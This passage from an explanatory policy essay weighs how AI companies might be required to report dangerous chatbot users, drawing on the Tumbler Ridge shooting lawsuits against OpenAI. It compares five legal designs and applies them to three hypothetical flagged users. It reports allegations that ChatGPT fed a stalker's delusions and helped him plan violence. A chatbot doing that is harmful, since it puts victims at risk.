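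The other theories could succeed without obliging anyone to call the police. A product liability ruling would push OpenAI to change how ChatGPT answers violent users. Aiding and abetting is harder to prove. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by providing their ordinary services to the group responsible and failing to remove it. That reasoning would also make it hard to hold OpenAI liable for its silence, though perhaps not for what ChatGPT told the shooter.

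A stalking victim in California alleges that ChatGPT worsened a man's delusions and helped him plan violence, and that the danger will return when he regains access to it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. The complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes a claim under another theory, negligent entrustment. The classic example is lending a car to someone who is obviously drunk. If a court accepted the comparison, a company that knew a user was dangerous would have to take the chatbot away, but not necessarily tell anyone. OpenAI did take it away from the Tumbler Ridge shooter, who then opened a second account.

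Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that British Columbia's own suit makes two complaints. The province repeats the families' allegation that OpenAI's leaders overruled reviewers who wanted to tell the RCMP. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," it argues in the filing. It also accuses OpenAI of advertising protections for minors and the public that were inadequate and unenforced. A ruling on the first complaint could oblige other developers to report users like the shooter, while a ruling on the second might only lead them to promise less protection.

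OpenAI wants the families' cases heard in Canada. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes motions in which the company argues that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's police, mental health treatment, gun laws and schools, and that the witnesses and records are there. When reporters asked why the province had sued in California, Sharma said that the United States is where OpenAI decided not to report.

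If the cases move to British Columbia, judges there will have no settled Canadian equivalent of *Tarasoff* to apply. The nearest authority is *Smith v. Jones* (1999), in which a man charged with assaulting a sex worker told a psychiatrist hired by his own lawyer that he planned to kidnap and kill others in Vancouver. The Supreme Court of Canada held that even legal privilege is set aside when there is a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group. It added that a danger could be imminent without a fixed date if it created a sense of urgency. That definition would fit mass shootings much better than the ordinary meaning of "imminent". But the Court only allowed the psychiatrist to speak, and did not rule that he would have been liable for staying silent.

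The suits could also end in a settlement, which might compensate the families but would leave other developers not knowing when they must call the police. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the September lawsuits on OpenAI for walking away from mediation. Judge Corley's order of 3 December concerned access to the shooter's conversations and did not decide whether the company had a duty to act.

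A duty created by a court has another drawback for developers, because a jury decides only after somebody has died what a careful company would have done. A legislature can set the threshold for reporting in advance and protect companies that follow it.

### Five designs compared

The authors of these proposals leave some details open, so the table fills a few of them from the laws the proposals resemble.

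| Design | Trigger | Harm covered | Who receives the report | Sanction for silence | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards (Diab) | The company's own test, which experts help to write | Mainly violence to others | The police | None | Advice from police and clinicians |
| Compulsory disclosure (Geist, Bill C-34) | No duty to refer anyone | Under C-34, a risk of death or serious injury | The regulator and the public | Penalties for failing to disclose | No personal information in the plan |
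| Narrow duty (Lior) | A flag, then a human review that finds serious danger | Future violence, and possibly self-harm | The police, the victim or an emergency contact | Damages | No duty over chats that nobody has read |
| Bank-style reports (Marple) | Suspicion | Any crime the legislature lists | The police or a triage body | Fines | Trained assessors, if there is a triage body |
| Queensland's offence | Belief, or information that ought to produce it | Past or continuing child sexual abuse | The police | Up to three years in prison | The defence of reasonable excuse |

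### Voluntary standards and compulsory disclosure

Canada's AI minister obtained assurances from OpenAI in March 2026. Under the voluntary approach that Diab prefers, the federal and provincial governments would negotiate similar agreements with the other large AI companies.

The weakness of voluntary standards is that a company can decline to sign, or sign and later withdraw. The threshold that allowed OpenAI to make no report in June 2025 was also voluntary. Diab replies that a strict duty would make technology companies predict violent crime, which they are badly equipped to do. That is a good reason to give them expert help, but not a reason to let them refuse it. Voluntary standards are most attractive as a first step, while nobody knows which test works best.

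Compulsory disclosure would let companies choose their own test but make it visible to outsiders. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Geist proposes a law requiring companies to fully disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. He wrote before C-34 appeared, when politicians were considering reviving an earlier online harms bill and extending it to chatbots. That bill had deliberately exempted private messages and proactive searches. In 2021, Canada's government had suggested monitoring and rapid reports to the police, and critics warned that companies would report too much lawful speech. Geist feared that a reporting duty for chatbots would bring back the 2021 plans.

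A company could comply with Geist's law and still refer nobody. If C-34 had been in force in June 2025, OpenAI could have published its threshold and not reported the shooter. Supporters can answer that the threshold might not have survived publication, because police chiefs, victims' groups and the regulator could have objected to it before anyone died. But they might not have noticed the problem, because a promise to report "credible and imminent" threats sounds sensible until a case like Tumbler Ridge shows what it excludes.

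Disclosure also leaves ordinary users' privacy almost intact, and it would give legislators some of the figures they need to judge a stronger duty. They now have to rely on one company's total and a few press reports.

### A narrow duty after human review

Lior's proposal would apply once software had flagged a conversation and a person had read it, a stage OpenAI's reviewers had already reached in June 2025. The company would then have to take reasonable care to protect people, which could mean restricting the account, contacting someone the user had named, or, in extreme cases, alerting the police.

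This duty would require a company to decide carefully whether to report a user. The main objection is that violence is hard to predict, but a company that read the whole conversation, consulted an expert and recorded its reasons should not be liable merely because it was wrong. In practice, juries that have seen photographs of the victims may find it hard to accept that a mistake was reasonable. A statute could help by listing the steps that count as reasonable care.

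The duty might also protect privacy. Lior expects that companies would respond by letting staff read only the conversations a classifier had flagged. Employees would then have less opportunity than they may have now to browse ordinary users' chats. But Lior warns that human oversight has proved fragile in other technologies. A reviewer who has dismissed 500 false alarms in a week, for example, may not read the next conversation closely.

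### Bank-style reports and a triage body

A duty modelled on the one for banks, as in Marple's comparison, would lower the threshold for reporting to suspicion and leave more of the sorting to the authorities. If the company with a billion users in the earlier example reported one in 25 of its 100,000 flags, as the banks in the 2017 survey did with their alerts, it would file 4,000 reports. Even if these included all 90 of the attackers it had flagged, about 98 per cent would be wrong.

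Sending the reports to an independent body would spare the police much of this work. Diab describes a proposal for a digital safety commission with trained threat assessors, who would send the police only the cases that worried them. Canada's financial intelligence agency does something similar with banks' reports. If each report took an hour, two or three assessors could read all 4,000 in a year. But if heavy fines led the company to forward all 100,000 flags, the body would need more than 50 assessors for this one company.

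Diab's objections to mandatory reports, the lack of context and the constant scanning, also apply to a triage body. A legislature could give the assessors more context by letting them check gun licences and previous police calls, which would have been revealing at Tumbler Ridge. But the scanning would continue, and giving a new agency access to both chats and police files would create another privacy risk.

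### A criminal offence copied from Queensland

The main objection to copying section 229BC is still that companies would respond by having fewer people read flagged chats. Supporters of the offence could reply that executives can also be personally liable, since a manager who reads a credible admission of child abuse and orders a reviewer to ignore it risks prosecution. If the plaintiffs are right that OpenAI's leaders overruled its safety staff, a similar offence covering planned violence might have changed their decision.

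A legislature could keep that benefit with less risk to junior employees by imposing the duty and the fine on the company, protecting any employee who reports in good faith, and reserving criminal penalties for managers who deliberately block a referral.

### Three conversations under the five designs

The designs differ most clearly when applied to the same conversations. Suppose software flags the following three users and an employee reads what each has written.

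- A man of 50 admits that he sexually abused his niece 12 years ago, when she was nine. He took no photographs and has no contact with children now.
- A man of 19 spends six weeks asking about school shooters. He admires some of them and wants to know what they wore and what they wrote beforehand. He mentions no target, weapon or plan.
- A man of 35 writes that he will kill his former wife outside her workplace on Friday. He gives her full name and the address.

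| Design | Past abuse | Fixation on shootings | Named target and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | Probably no referral | Possible referral | Referral |
| Compulsory disclosure | As the company's policy provides | As the company's policy provides | As the company's policy provides |
| Narrow duty | No duty | Uncertain | Duty to act |
| Bank-style reports | Report, if the law lists child abuse | Probably a report | Report |
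| Queensland's offence | Report, if the account is believable | No duty | No duty |

**The admission of abuse.** A test like OpenAI's would exclude the uncle, because he poses no imminent danger. Lior's duty would probably exclude him too, since it exists to protect people from future harm. The figures published under C-34 would not include him either, because they cover only the risk that someone will cause death or serious injury. Queensland's offence would require an employee who believed him to tell the police. Queensland excuses silence when the victim is now an adult and does not want the police to know, but the employee cannot ask the niece. A bank-style duty would also work reasonably well here if the legislature listed child abuse, because a report about events 12 years ago can wait 30 days.

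**The fixation.** The 19-year-old is the hardest case, and the closest to what OpenAI says it saw before Tumbler Ridge. C-34's emergency provision would not clearly apply, because he has not expressed an intention to hurt anyone. A company using OpenAI's newer criteria might refer him even without a target or a date. Under Lior's duty, the result would depend on whether the court required an identifiable victim, and a careful company might meet the duty by restricting his account and watching for a second one. A bank-style rule would probably require a report on him, and also on many students, novelists and people who watch a lot of crime documentaries. A triage body with access to police records could find out whether he had recently applied for a gun licence, which the decision-makers in the other designs could not do.

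**The named target.** Under its present policy, OpenAI refers users who name a victim and a day, as it did in Florida. A legal duty would therefore matter mainly for companies that have no review team or would prefer to avoid the publicity. Lior's duty might also require the company to warn the former wife, whom it could reach at her workplace. The bank rules would need a much shorter deadline, since a report filed within the usual 30 days could arrive almost a month after her death.

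If a legislature copied Queensland's offence word for word, nobody would have to report the man who plans to kill his former wife, or the 19-year-old. To cover either of them, it would have to add future violence and a test for deciding which threats are real. The confession laws contain no such test because a priest has to judge only whether a child has been abused.
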